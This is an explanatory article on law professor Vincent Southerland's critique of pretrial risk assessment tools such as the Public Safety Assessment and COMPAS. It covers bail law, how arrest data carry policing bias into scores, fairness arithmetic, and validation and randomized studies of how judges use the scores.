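# Vincent Southerland on pretrial risk assessment tools and bail reform

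## Who Southerland is and what he says about bail and risk scores

Vincent Southerland is an American lawyer and law professor who writes about race and criminal justice. He defended people in criminal court before he came to New York University (NYU), and much of his public work since 2017 concerns pretrial risk assessment tools. These formulas use facts about an arrested person to estimate the chance that they will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. In many parts of the United States, judges see the resulting scores when deciding whether to release someone or jail them until trial. Southerland argues that the scores bring the racism of policing into that decision. He also wants to end cash bail, which complicates his position because many reformers with the same goal adopted the tools to achieve it.

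### After an arrest

A person who is arrested usually has a first hearing before a judge or magistrate within a day or two. The judge decides where the person will spend the weeks or months until the case ends, not whether they are guilty. The judge can release the person on recognizance, which means on a promise to return to court, with no payment, or can add conditions such as supervision. The judge can also set cash bail, which is money the court requires before releasing the person and refunds if they return to court. Under preventive detention, the judge orders the person jailed without setting bail, on the ground that they are dangerous or likely to flee.

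People who cannot raise the full amount of bail often turn to a bail bondsman, a business that guarantees the money for a nonrefundable fee. Those who cannot afford the fee stay in jail. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions, lists the possible consequences: long stays in overcrowded jails, strain on family and work, and pressure to plead guilty even if innocent.

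The complaint dates back to at least 1954, when the law professor Caleb Foote studied the Philadelphia courts. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *The two-tiered justice system* (2017), he concluded that judges used high bail to fight crime waves and to punish people accused of offenses the judges particularly disliked. Neither is a proper use of bail, whose traditional purpose is to bring the accused back to court.

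In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a judge may jail someone before trial for being dangerous, and not just for being likely to flee. Congress had passed the Bail Reform Act of 1984 because it was alarmed by crimes committed by people on release. The Act lets a federal judge detain a person facing serious charges if the government proves by clear and convincing evidence, at a hearing where both sides can argue, that no condition of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. Prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom they described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. An appeals court struck down the detention provision, reasoning that criminal law holds people to account for past actions, not anticipated ones. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on May 26.

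Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that this kind of detention is regulation, not punishment. He relied heavily on the Act's limits. It covers only grave charges, and the accused person may have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and a higher court can review the order immediately. Salerno and Cafaro had argued that the Act was invalid in every possible case. That is the hardest kind of challenge to win, because the Court could reject it by finding that judges could lawfully apply the Act to some people. Bail reformers like to cite a passage near the end of the opinion, which says that in American society "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial is the "carefully limited exception," although the opinion upheld detention.

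Rehnquist's opinion in *Salerno* also repeated an earlier remark of the Court that "there is nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct," so the Constitution did not bar forecasting as such. But the Court never stated how likely a crime must be before a judge may jail someone to prevent it, so even if a risk tool supplies a percentage, the judge has no threshold from *Salerno* to compare it with. Brandon Buskey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), pointed to that gap at a 2017 meeting recorded in *What Does Fairness Look Like?* (Southerland and Woods, 2018).

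Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, and one of his arguments applies well beyond mafia cases. He wrote that setting bail at $1 million has the same result as refusing bail altogether. The same is true of $1,000 if the person does not have it. A judge who sets bail higher than a person can afford is in effect detaining that person, and can do so without the findings on which Rehnquist relied.

Bail law varies by state. In New York, where Southerland practiced, judges setting bail could not consider a defendant's future dangerousness. Advocacy groups reminded Governor Andrew Cuomo of this in a November 2017 letter, which Southerland and Woods included with their report. The legislature had considered letting judges weigh dangerousness but declined, partly out of concern that such predictions would be speculative and would do the most harm to poor communities of color.

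### Why reformers turned to scores

An obvious fix for cash bail is to eliminate it and give judges better information. The Atlantic's *The Bail-Reform Tool That Activists Want Abolished*, published in September 2018, opens with a case that shows the appeal. Police in New Jersey arrested Tyler Hubbard, then 22, after a fight with his stepfather, and he faced a charge of aggravated assault. His lawyer told him that under the old system a judge would have set bail at around $50,000, far more than he could afford. But New Jersey had nearly eliminated cash bail at the start of 2017 and adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool developed with money from the Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures. The judge looked at Hubbard's PSA scores and released him with monitoring, and he kept the automotive technician job he had started two weeks earlier.

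New Jersey introduced a risk score and abolished bail at the same time, so its results don't show how much each change mattered. The case for the tools starts with the fact that judges already guess which defendants will return to court and which will get into trouble. Cherise Fanno Burdeen, then head of the Pretrial Justice Institute, told The Atlantic that a tool could make those judgments more objective and easier to check for bias. Reformers hoped more accurate sorting would show that most people could safely go home. Southerland and Woods add that the tools also appeal to officials for a political reason, because a score shields them from blame when a release goes wrong.

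Defense lawyers found this persuasive too. In May 2017, five defense organizations, including the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, issued a joint statement calling for validated tools in every jurisdiction, provided that courts also held proper hearings and tracked outcomes by race. Southerland and Woods reprinted the statement. Southerland, a former public defender, took up the subject that same year, so he could not assume that other defense lawyers opposed the tools.

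The scores are advisory. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes judges combining predictions, bail recommendations and their own discretion. In *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools (Algorithms)*, The Bail Project counts at least 60 jurisdictions that use the tools and estimates that about a quarter of Americans live where they would be scored if arrested.

### From the Bronx to NYU

Southerland was 13 when he watched news footage of police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. *Change Agent*, NYU Law's profile of him, traces his interest in race and policing to that moment. He earned his law degree at Temple University, clerked for two federal judges, held a fellowship at Georgetown and worked as a staff attorney at The Bronx Defenders, a public defense office in New York City.

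There he treated risk scores like any other evidence. When a score favored his client, he cited it in arguing for release. When it did not, he suggested problems with the calculation. He told NYU Law in 2022 that, with everything else going on in the courtroom, he had not thought deeply at the time about the scores' broader role. He had since come to believe that they had an "outsized influence," and that similar formulas ran through policing, sentencing, probation and parole, "humming along without much of a challenge to them." His account shows that a favorable score can be a real help to a defender, and that a lawyer focused on a single client has little occasion to ask how the scores affect other defendants.

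Southerland also became involved in bail reform through his work in the Bronx. He referred clients who could not pay bail to the Bronx Freedom Fund, a charity that posted it for them and reused the money once they had returned to court. Robin Steinberg, who ran The Bronx Defenders, later founded The Bail Project on the same model and invited him onto its board, where he has served since it began in 2017. The Bail Project opposes using pretrial tools in deciding whether to jail someone. This is the organization's policy, and Southerland may not agree with all of it.

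Southerland then spent seven years at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights law organization that the NAACP founded but that has been completely separate from it since 1957. He became a senior counsel there. According to his biography in NYU Law's *Faculty Director*, he represented people sentenced to death and children sentenced to life without parole, and he led LDF's advocacy on race and policing. In 2015 he returned to public defense at the Federal Defenders in Manhattan, and in February 2017 he became the first executive director of NYU's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law.

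Southerland no longer holds that title and is now an associate professor of law, director of the school's Criminal Defense and Reentry Clinic, and the center's faculty director. Patrice Sulton is the center's executive director. Hammer & Hope's contributor biography, *Vincent M. Southerland*, lists the same posts for him.

### His statements, from 2017 to 2022

Southerland began with a closed-door discussion of race and pretrial tools, which his center and the ACLU held at NYU on November 16 and 17, 2017. The participants, about fifty in all, included Arnold Foundation staff, computer scientists who study fairness, public defenders, community organizers, a conservative reform group, and James Cadogan of LDF. Southerland led the opening conversation with two speakers who had been incarcerated, and he moderated the last panel. The participants disagreed about whether courts should use the tools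 at all. In October 2018, he and Andrea Woods of the ACLU published an account of the meeting. It describes the group's views, so it is weak evidence of his own.

Southerland gave his own view in "With AI and Criminal Justice, the Devil Is in the Data," an essay for the ACLU published on April 9, 2018. He worried mainly that police data record biased policing and that formulas built on the data will repeat it. He set conditions for using the formulas rather than concluding that courts should abandon them. He wrote that anyone who uses a risk tool must make eradicating racism its ultimate goal, and that the tool must account for bias the data reveal. People with experience of the criminal justice system should help interpret the numbers, and courts using the tools should be committed to due process and to reducing incarceration. He also backed algorithmic impact assessments, a proposal from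 the research institute AI Now that would have agencies publish how and when they use algorithms and open them to independent audit and public challenge.

Less than four months later, in July 2018, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, the research and education arm of a large civil rights coalition, released the Shared Statement on pretrial tools. The list of signers in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* has 119 entries, including Southerland's center at number 19 and LDF at number 70. Southerland is connected to the statement through the center, since he had left LDF about three years earlier. Monique Dixon, LDF's deputy director of policy, spoke for LDF in the Leadership Conference's press release, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, which does not quote Southerland. The Atlantic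 credits the Leadership Conference with shepherding the statement, and there is no good reason to call Southerland its author.

He defended the decision to sign. In The Atlantic that September, he warned that the tools could amount to "racial profiling 2.0" because they predict what a person may do from what groups associated with that person have done. He granted that sweeping reform might make the system more complicated, but considered that a minor drawback when people's liberty was at stake.

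The signers of the Shared Statement want jurisdictions to end secured money bail and release most accused people without risk tools. They set rules for the tools only as a fallback, for places that use them anyway. Southerland's April essay starts from roughly that fallback, though it also covers more of the criminal justice system than the bail hearing. The two positions can coexist as a first and second choice, but a court administrator who read only the essay would find a list of conditions for using the tools rather than the Shared Statement's advice to do without them.

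*The Intersection of Race and Algorithmic Tools in the Criminal Legal System* (Southerland, 2021), published in the *Maryland Law Review*, is his fullest treatment of the subject and maintains his conditional position. He examines algorithmic tools from policing onward and recommends how they should be designed and overseen. He calls his outlook a "pragmatic abolitionist ethos," meaning that the system should gradually move its money out of incarceration and into community well-being and rehabilitation, rather than close the criminal courts at once. This outlook helps explain why he proposes rules for tools he criticizes so strongly. He expects them to be around for some time and would rather turn them toward release and investment than leave them as they are.

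On bail itself, he sounds closer to the Shared Statement. Vitkin, in *Criminal Justice Reform Series [Part III]*, asked him about risk algorithms in an undated interview for the *Brown Political Review*, which seems from Southerland's job titles to date from about 2021. He agreed with the critics and said he would prefer to release as many people as possible and help them get back to court with rides, text reminders and phone calls. His plan doesn't use risk scores. He reasoned that most people want to resolve their cases, and that experience shows courts can release most of them without worrying about public safety or whether they will return.

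In the March 2022 NYU Law article on his *Maryland Law Review* piece, Southerland returned to the conditional view. He acknowledged that the tools were unlikely to be abolished immediately and stressed that what matters is how people build and use them. He appears to have said little in public about pretrial tools or bail since.

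## How arrest records become a risk score, and where race enters

The PSA is a short point scale. A clerk could work out the scores by hand from a person's criminal record, and the formula does not learn from new cases. According to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), Arnold Ventures built the tool from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Researchers chose nine facts that tended to go along with a missed court date or a new arrest, and gave each one points based on how strong the link was.

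The tool produces three results, and some facts count toward more than one. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes the tool and helps courts use it.

| Fact about the person | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
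| Current charge is violent and age is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions (1–2 / 3 or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court in past two years (once / more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
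| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The first two totals convert to categories from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. On the new-arrest scale, 3 or 4 points is category 3, 7 or 8 is category 5, and 9 or more is category 6. The violence total converts to a yes-or-no flag, which becomes "yes" at 4 points.

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has one misdemeanor conviction and a pending trespassing charge, and he missed one court date last year. On the new-arrest scale he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. That makes 7 points and puts him in category 5. Without the trespassing charge he would have 4 points and be in category 3. His missed-court category is 4 with or without the charge, and he does not get the violence flag.

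The PSA's factors do not include race or neighborhood. According to NYU Law's summary of his 2021 article, Southerland also complains that developers do not always reveal their factors and weights, and that most tools combine the risk of a new arrest with the risk of a missed court date. Neither complaint applies to the PSA. His objection to the underlying data is harder to answer, because publishing a formula does not correct the records it uses.

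### What policing puts into the record

Police decide whom to stop and whom to arrest, so arrest records partly reflect those decisions. In his 2018 ACLU essay, Southerland supported this with figures from three cities. In Ferguson, Missouri, Black people made up 67 percent of the population but 85 percent of vehicle stops, 93 percent of arrests and 95 percent of jaywalking charges. In Newark, Black people made up 54 percent of the population but 79 percent of arrests, and police were 2.5 times as likely to stop them as to stop white people. In New York City, 83 percent of stops were of Black and Latino residents, and 88 percent of stops led to no further action.

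Population comparisons alone cannot show whether a disparity comes from biased policing or from differences in conduct. The jaywalking figure is stronger evidence of bias than the others because officers have wide discretion over whether to charge someone with it. The New York figures show whom the police were watching, but a stop that leads to no arrest or charge adds no points to a PSA score.

Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, give an example closer to the bail hearing. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency was redesigning its own pretrial tool with data from 2009 to 2015, and courts had found the city's arrest practices unconstitutional for part of that period. (Southerland belonged to the MacArthur Foundation project that commissioned their brief and whose members commented on drafts.)

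Southerland also objects that arrest statistics do not show how a case ended. Police may arrest many people in a neighborhood, and it will look dangerous in the data even if prosecutors later drop the charges. This objection applies only partly to the PSA, which counts past convictions, so an arrest last year that did not lead to a conviction adds no points. But a pending charge adds three points on the new-arrest scale, more than any other single factor, even if a prosecutor drops it a month later.

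Arrests that lead to dropped charges also count in the outcome the tool predicts. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* defines that outcome as any arrest during pretrial release, including a citation or summons, with no exception for charges that are later dropped. The developers chose the weights to forecast arrests defined this way.

Southerland's third point is that more patrols in a neighborhood produce more arrests, which then seem to justify more patrols. In the 2021 article he cites HRDAG's 2016 test of PredPol, software that forecasts where crime will happen. HRDAG ran the software on Oakland crime data to predict drug crime. It picked out low-income neighborhoods of color, although public health data suggested that drug use was spread more evenly across the city.

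That evidence applies more to predictive policing than to the PSA, which does not direct patrols. A similar loop could still occur in the courts. If a high score leads a judge to jail someone, and the person pleads guilty to get out, the conviction will add points to their score after the next arrest.

Uneven policing can distort arrest data. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 400 commit an offense. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter of those in the second. The records then show 200 arrests in the first group and 100 in the second, even though both groups behaved the same way. A researcher who had only the records would conclude that the first group was twice as risky.

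Comparing the forecasts with later arrests would not expose the mistake, because if police kept working in the same way, the forecasts of 20 percent and 10 percent would both come true. This can happen even if the formula leaves out race. Twice as many people in the first group would have a pending charge at their next hearing, and that charge would add points to each of their scores.

### The dispute over COMPAS

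The best-known argument about race and risk scores is about a different tool, COMPAS, made by a company then called Northpointe. COMPAS uses answers to about 137 questions to score people from 1 to 10, and courts have used it for bail and parole. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica compared the scores of roughly ten thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years.

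Huq's *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) describes a dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica found that the false positive rate, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but had been labeled higher risk, was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. It counted medium scores as higher risk. Northpointe replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. In his 2018 essay, Southerland cited ProPublica's finding but not Northpointe's reply.

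Both sides can be right. The reason is arithmetic, and it depends on the base rate, the share of a group that police arrest again. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the relation in a paper that Southerland and Woods list among the readings for the 2017 meeting at NYU:

False positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. TPR (true positive rate) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged.

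Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.5 and a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.6 in each of two groups. Half of the people it flags in each group go on to have a new arrest, so a flag indicates the same chance of a new arrest in both. The tool also flags 60 percent of the people in each group who go on to have a new arrest. The groups differ only in their base rates of new arrest, which are 40 percent and 20 percent.

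| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 40% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 240 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 600 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 240 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 15% |

A person who would not be arrested again is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The developers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 15 percent and keep the PPV at 0.5, but the tool would then flag only 22.5 percent of the people in that group who go on to have a new arrest, instead of 60 percent. As long as the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the two groups can't have the same PPV, the same false positive rate and the same share of future arrestees flagged.

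Which inequality matters more is a moral question. A judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant will care about calibration. A defendant who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The participants in the 2017 meeting did not agree on a measure. The Shared Statement, as published by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, calls for each jurisdiction to choose the measure that best avoids burdening one racial group with errors, and for tools to give far more weight to avoiding false positives than to avoiding missed risks. Huq thinks false positive rates are the wrong test and would ask what net burden a tool places on a racial minority over time.

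Southerland's argument about the data raises a problem that neither ProPublica nor Northpointe could resolve with arrest records, because the base rates in the formula measure arrests, not offending. In the earlier example, police caught half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. A calibrated 20 percent risk of arrest would then correspond to a 40 percent chance of offending in the first group and an 80 percent chance in the second. Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but the example shows why calibration to arrests cannot establish that a tool is free of racial bias.

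### Violent arrests, missed court dates and the validation studies

The argument is most persuasive for minor offenses. Robinson and Koepke cite research showing that police have for decades arrested Black people for many misdemeanors at higher rates than white people in similar situations. Minor arrests are also a large part of what most pretrial tools predict, since only a minority of new arrests involve an allegation of violence.

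Arrests for violent crime depend less on where officers patrol, because a victim or witness often calls the police. These arrests still depend on who reports crimes and which cases police pursue, so they are an imperfect record of conduct, but the distortion is probably smaller than for trespassing or drug possession.

Southerland's argument about policing is weakest for the PSA's missed-court scale. Five of the scale's seven possible points come from earlier missed court dates, which are taken from the court's own records, so extra patrols cannot directly add to them. The other two points come from a pending charge and a prior conviction, and frequent arrests also give a person more court dates to miss.

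Robinson and Koepke point out that people usually miss court dates for reasons that have little to do with flight, such as missing a bus, being unable to find child care or misreading the schedule. Even if this scale predicts missed dates accurately, a judge may therefore learn very little from it about who would flee.

Validation studies test whether the scores match what later happens. Southerland and Woods explain that a tool is valid if people with the lowest scores have the lowest failure rates and people with the highest scores have the highest. Many studies also check whether the tool predicts equally well across racial groups. Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, treats this as a separate question from whether the tool puts a larger share of Black defendants in the high categories, which can happen even when it predicts equally well for every group.

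Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research states that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups. The organization has a stake in this claim, but some local studies support it. According to its summary of a study in Fulton County, Georgia, researchers found no evidence that people of color received higher scores than their outcomes warranted.

*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined 22,387 felony cases from the New Mexico county that includes Albuquerque. The PSA performed similarly across racial groups in predicting missed court dates and new arrests, but its violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants. Overall accuracy was modest, with AUC values from 0.58 to 0.69. AUC is the chance that a person who had the outcome scored higher than a person who did not, so a coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect ranking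 gives 1.

More recent work offers the tool's defenders less support. In December 2025, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg reported on 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. The court appearance rate fell from 90 percent in the lowest risk category for missing court to 48.5 percent in the highest, so the scores clearly had predictive value. But race and ethnicity data were missing for 64.6 percent of the sample, and the researchers could not test for racial bias. They still recommended that New Mexico keep using the PSA.

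The PSA is worst at predicting violence, even though arrest data are probably more trustworthy for violent crime than for minor crime. Robinson and Koepke report that even people with the highest forecast have only about an 8 percent chance of being arrested for a violent crime within roughly six months. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) write that jurisdictions have consistently found the violence flag unreliable and prone to overstating risk. Officials in Multnomah County, Oregon, calculate the flag but leave it out of the report that judges see.

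Together, the local studies do not show that the PSA consistently overstates the risk of a new arrest for Black defendants. This counts in the tool's favor, especially compared with a judge's unaided guess, which may contain unmeasured racial bias. But the studies measure the tool's accuracy against later arrests, so they cannot test Southerland's claim that the arrests themselves are biased. They also follow only people whom judges released, not those who stayed in jail.

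### Correcting for biased data

The Shared Statement suggests exploring corrective weights, which designers would use to adjust the formula to offset the effects of heavier policing and similar practices. This could help meet Southerland's condition that tools account for bias in the data.

In the example with 200 and 100 recorded arrests, a designer can easily correct the data by counting each arrest in the first group as two offenses and each arrest in the second as four, which gives 400 for both groups. But this works only because the example gives the share of offenders whom police caught. A real designer would have to estimate that share for each group, place and type of crime. HRDAG could compare Oakland's drug arrests with public health data, but many offenses have no comparable outside measure.

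A designer who solved that problem would face a constitutional obstacle. Under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, courts apply their strictest test when a government treats people differently by race. The government must show a compelling purpose and a method that goes no further than that purpose requires. A formula that leaves out race faces a much easier test, even if it does more harm to Black defendants, unless a challenger can prove that officials intended the harm. The doctrine can therefore block a racial correction while leaving the original disparity in place. Huq concludes that the doctrine is poorly suited to judging these tools. Southerland makes a similar complaint in the *Maryland Law Review* and would require designers and officials to show that their tools do not perpetuate racial harm, regardless of intent.

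Yang and Dobbie argue in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) that some uses of race should be lawful. They point out that leaving race out of a formula does not remove its influence. If race is correlated with both criminal history and later arrests, the weight on criminal history will partly stand in for race. They propose two ways to remove this effect. In the first, designers include race when estimating the weights, so that the weight on criminal history reflects only its own connection to the outcome. They then enter the same value for race for every defendant when calculating scores. In the second, designers estimate the weights from white defendants alone and apply them to everyone.

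In tests on New York City pretrial data, both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used formulas. Yang and Dobbie argue that the methods respect equal protection because two people with the same record get the same score regardless of race. That also means the methods do not fully answer Southerland's objection, since a person whose record is longer because of heavier policing would still be scored on that record.

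More direct corrections are harder to defend legally. *Reprogramming Fairness*, an article about sentencing algorithms, proposes equalizing error rates across races, using affirmative action in university admissions as a model. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, so that model now offers little legal protection.

The Shared Statement also describes an option that does not require using race. It notes that pretrial tools "need not forecast future arrests at all" and argues that dropping those forecasts would remove the worst of the bias. A court could try this with the PSA by using only the missed-court scale. This would remove the forecasts most exposed to biased policing, but it would also remove information about new arrests that many judges want.

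## What judges do with the scores

New York City already uses a pretrial tool, the Release Assessment, that estimates only how likely a person is to attend every court date and does not forecast arrests. This suits a state where judges are not allowed to set bail on the grounds that someone is dangerous. Staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview people in holding cells before arraignment, their first court appearance, and look up their criminal records. The agency then gives the judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer a recommendation based on a score from 0 to 25. Judges are free to ignore the recommendation, as they are with the PSA, so the effect of any such tool on who goes to jail depends on how judges respond to it.

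### Similar recommendations, different decisions in New York

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 87 percent of Black people, 88 percent of Hispanic people and 85 percent of white people. Judges granted it in 63 percent of all cases.

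The racial gap was widest in violent felony cases, where New York's bail law leaves judges the most discretion. When the tool recommended release on recognizance in these cases, judges granted it to 26 percent of Black people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and 43 percent of white people. They set bail for 44 percent of Black people and 29 percent of white people in this group. Most of the others got supervised release, with conditions such as regular check-ins.

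Part of the Black-white gap came from criminal history and housing. Judges were less likely to follow a favorable recommendation if the person had a recent conviction, a pending case or no current address. The tool had already counted those facts, so they counted against the person twice. When Goh and colleagues controlled for these factors, along with charge, age, gender, borough and year, the gap in release on recognizance shrank from 17 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bail shrank from 15 points to 6.

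Racial bias may explain some of the remaining 9 points, but the data cannot show how much. The researchers had only broad charge categories, one of which combined robbery, sex offenses, homicide and kidnapping. If judges were responding to differences within those categories, the controls would have missed those differences. State law also requires judges to consider some things the tool leaves out, such as a history of using or possessing guns. Judges followed favorable recommendations in 48 percent of violent felony assault cases but only 11 percent of firearm and weapons cases.

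Goh and colleagues also could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations. Judges agreed with a recommendation to release in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases, but judges who never read the form could have produced the same pattern. The agreement rates do not measure the tool's influence, because every case in the study had a recommendation and there was no comparison group.

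Still, the study counts against a sweeping version of Southerland's argument. The agency redesigned this tool using data that overlapped with years of unconstitutional policing, yet the tool recommended release at nearly the same rate for each racial group. The large disparity appeared in the judges' decisions. One likely reason the tool's recommendations were so similar across groups is that it predicts court attendance. Goh and colleagues point out that the tools known to disadvantage Black and Hispanic people all predict new arrests.

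The city introduced the current version of the tool in late 2019, and the state's bail reform law took effect in January 2020, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix their effects. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Bail Reform at Five Years* partly avoids this problem because it covers the whole state. In violent felony cases in 2024, judges in the city set bail or ordered detention for 49 percent of Black people and 38 percent of white people. In the city's suburbs, which do not use its tool, the figures were 60 and 48 percent. The racial gap was about as wide in the suburbs, so the tool is unlikely to be the main source of the city's gap.

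### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the score and recommended that they not set money bail for people at low or moderate risk, though judges could override the recommendation. Kentucky is therefore a useful test of what happens when a state keeps money bail and pushes judges to use a risk assessment tool.

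The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. But judges gradually returned to their old habits, she told The Intercept (2020), and more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

Total releases rose less than no-money releases did. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Dropping the bail requirement for someone who would have paid it saves that person money but doesn't increase the number of people released.

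Stevenson's 2018 study found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for different trends across Kentucky's regions. That result counts equally against the claim that adopting a tool widens racial gaps and the hope that it would narrow them.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, asked a narrower question about the same law: how the recommendations, apart from the scores, affected judges' decisions. A score is a prediction, while a recommendation is advice on how to act on it, and courts usually introduce the two together. In Kentucky, most judges already had the scores before 2011, and the method of calculating them stayed the same. The law added recommendations for low- and moderate-risk cases but not for high-risk ones, so Albright could compare how decisions changed in the two groups between 2011 and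 2013.

Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that increase could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law, and adjusted for the rest. For cases close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

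Albright also looked at people facing misdemeanor charges who had no risk factors. Judges learn almost nothing new from these people's scores, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Her explanation is that a recommendation shields the judge from some of the blame if a release goes wrong. This matches what Southerland and Woods said about the tools' appeal to officials.

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023), contains the most direct field evidence that tools can widen racial gaps. Lenient recommendations increased the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because white defendants benefited more. Since the scores were the same, the increase came from how judges used the recommendations. The abstract of the 2025 version does not mention this racial result, so the result deserves less weight than the main finding.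 It is also compatible with Stevenson's result, because Albright compared bail decisions at a given score and Stevenson measured who stayed in jail.

New Jersey cannot settle the question for either side, because it adopted the PSA and nearly ended cash bail at the same time.

### Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomized trial can isolate a tool's effect because the law is the same for everyone in it. Researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab and other universities ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison. Racial disparity was a serious concern there. The Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports that from 2018 to 2020, Black residents were 5 percent of the county's population but 44 percent of referrals to its pretrial services.

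The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that this made their assignment essentially random. In half of the first hearings, the court commissioner, prosecutor and defense lawyer received the person's PSA scores and a recommendation. In the other half, they received neither. The commissioner, a judicial officer, then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond," Wisconsin's term for release on recognizance.

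The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), show that the PSA moved commissioners modestly toward its recommendations, which meant harsher decisions for some people. Among people in category 5 of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45 percent received signature bonds when the commissioner had the PSA and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

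These changes had no detectable effect on the other outcomes measured. In the group with the PSA, 28 percent of cases led to a new arrest or citation, compared with 27 percent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Danser and colleagues concluded that the PSA had neither helped nor harmed.

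They offered two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where actual rates of missed court dates rose only modestly with the scores. Bail itself may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimated that only about 5 percent of people would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on cash bail. For the other 95 percent, the commissioner's choice made no difference to the outcome, so better predictions could not have helped much.

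The trial is strong evidence that giving commissioners the PSA did not noticeably widen racial gaps in this county. But the same commissioners handled cases with and without the PSA, so they may have applied habits they learned from it to the cases without it. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to examine what would have happened if commissioners had followed the PSA's recommendations. Commissioners' decisions differed from those recommendations in 30 percent of cases when they did not see the PSA and in about 25 percent when they did. Seeing the PSA did not make them better at identifying who would miss court or be arrested again.

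Nobody in the trial followed the PSA automatically, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range for what its error rates would have been. Compared with the commissioners' decisions, following the PSA alone would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The pattern was especially strong for nonwhite people. This supports Southerland's worry about the scores, although the researchers present the interim results as an illustration of their method. It also suggests that the Dane County commissioners' freedom to disagree with the PSA protected some people from unnecessary cash bail.

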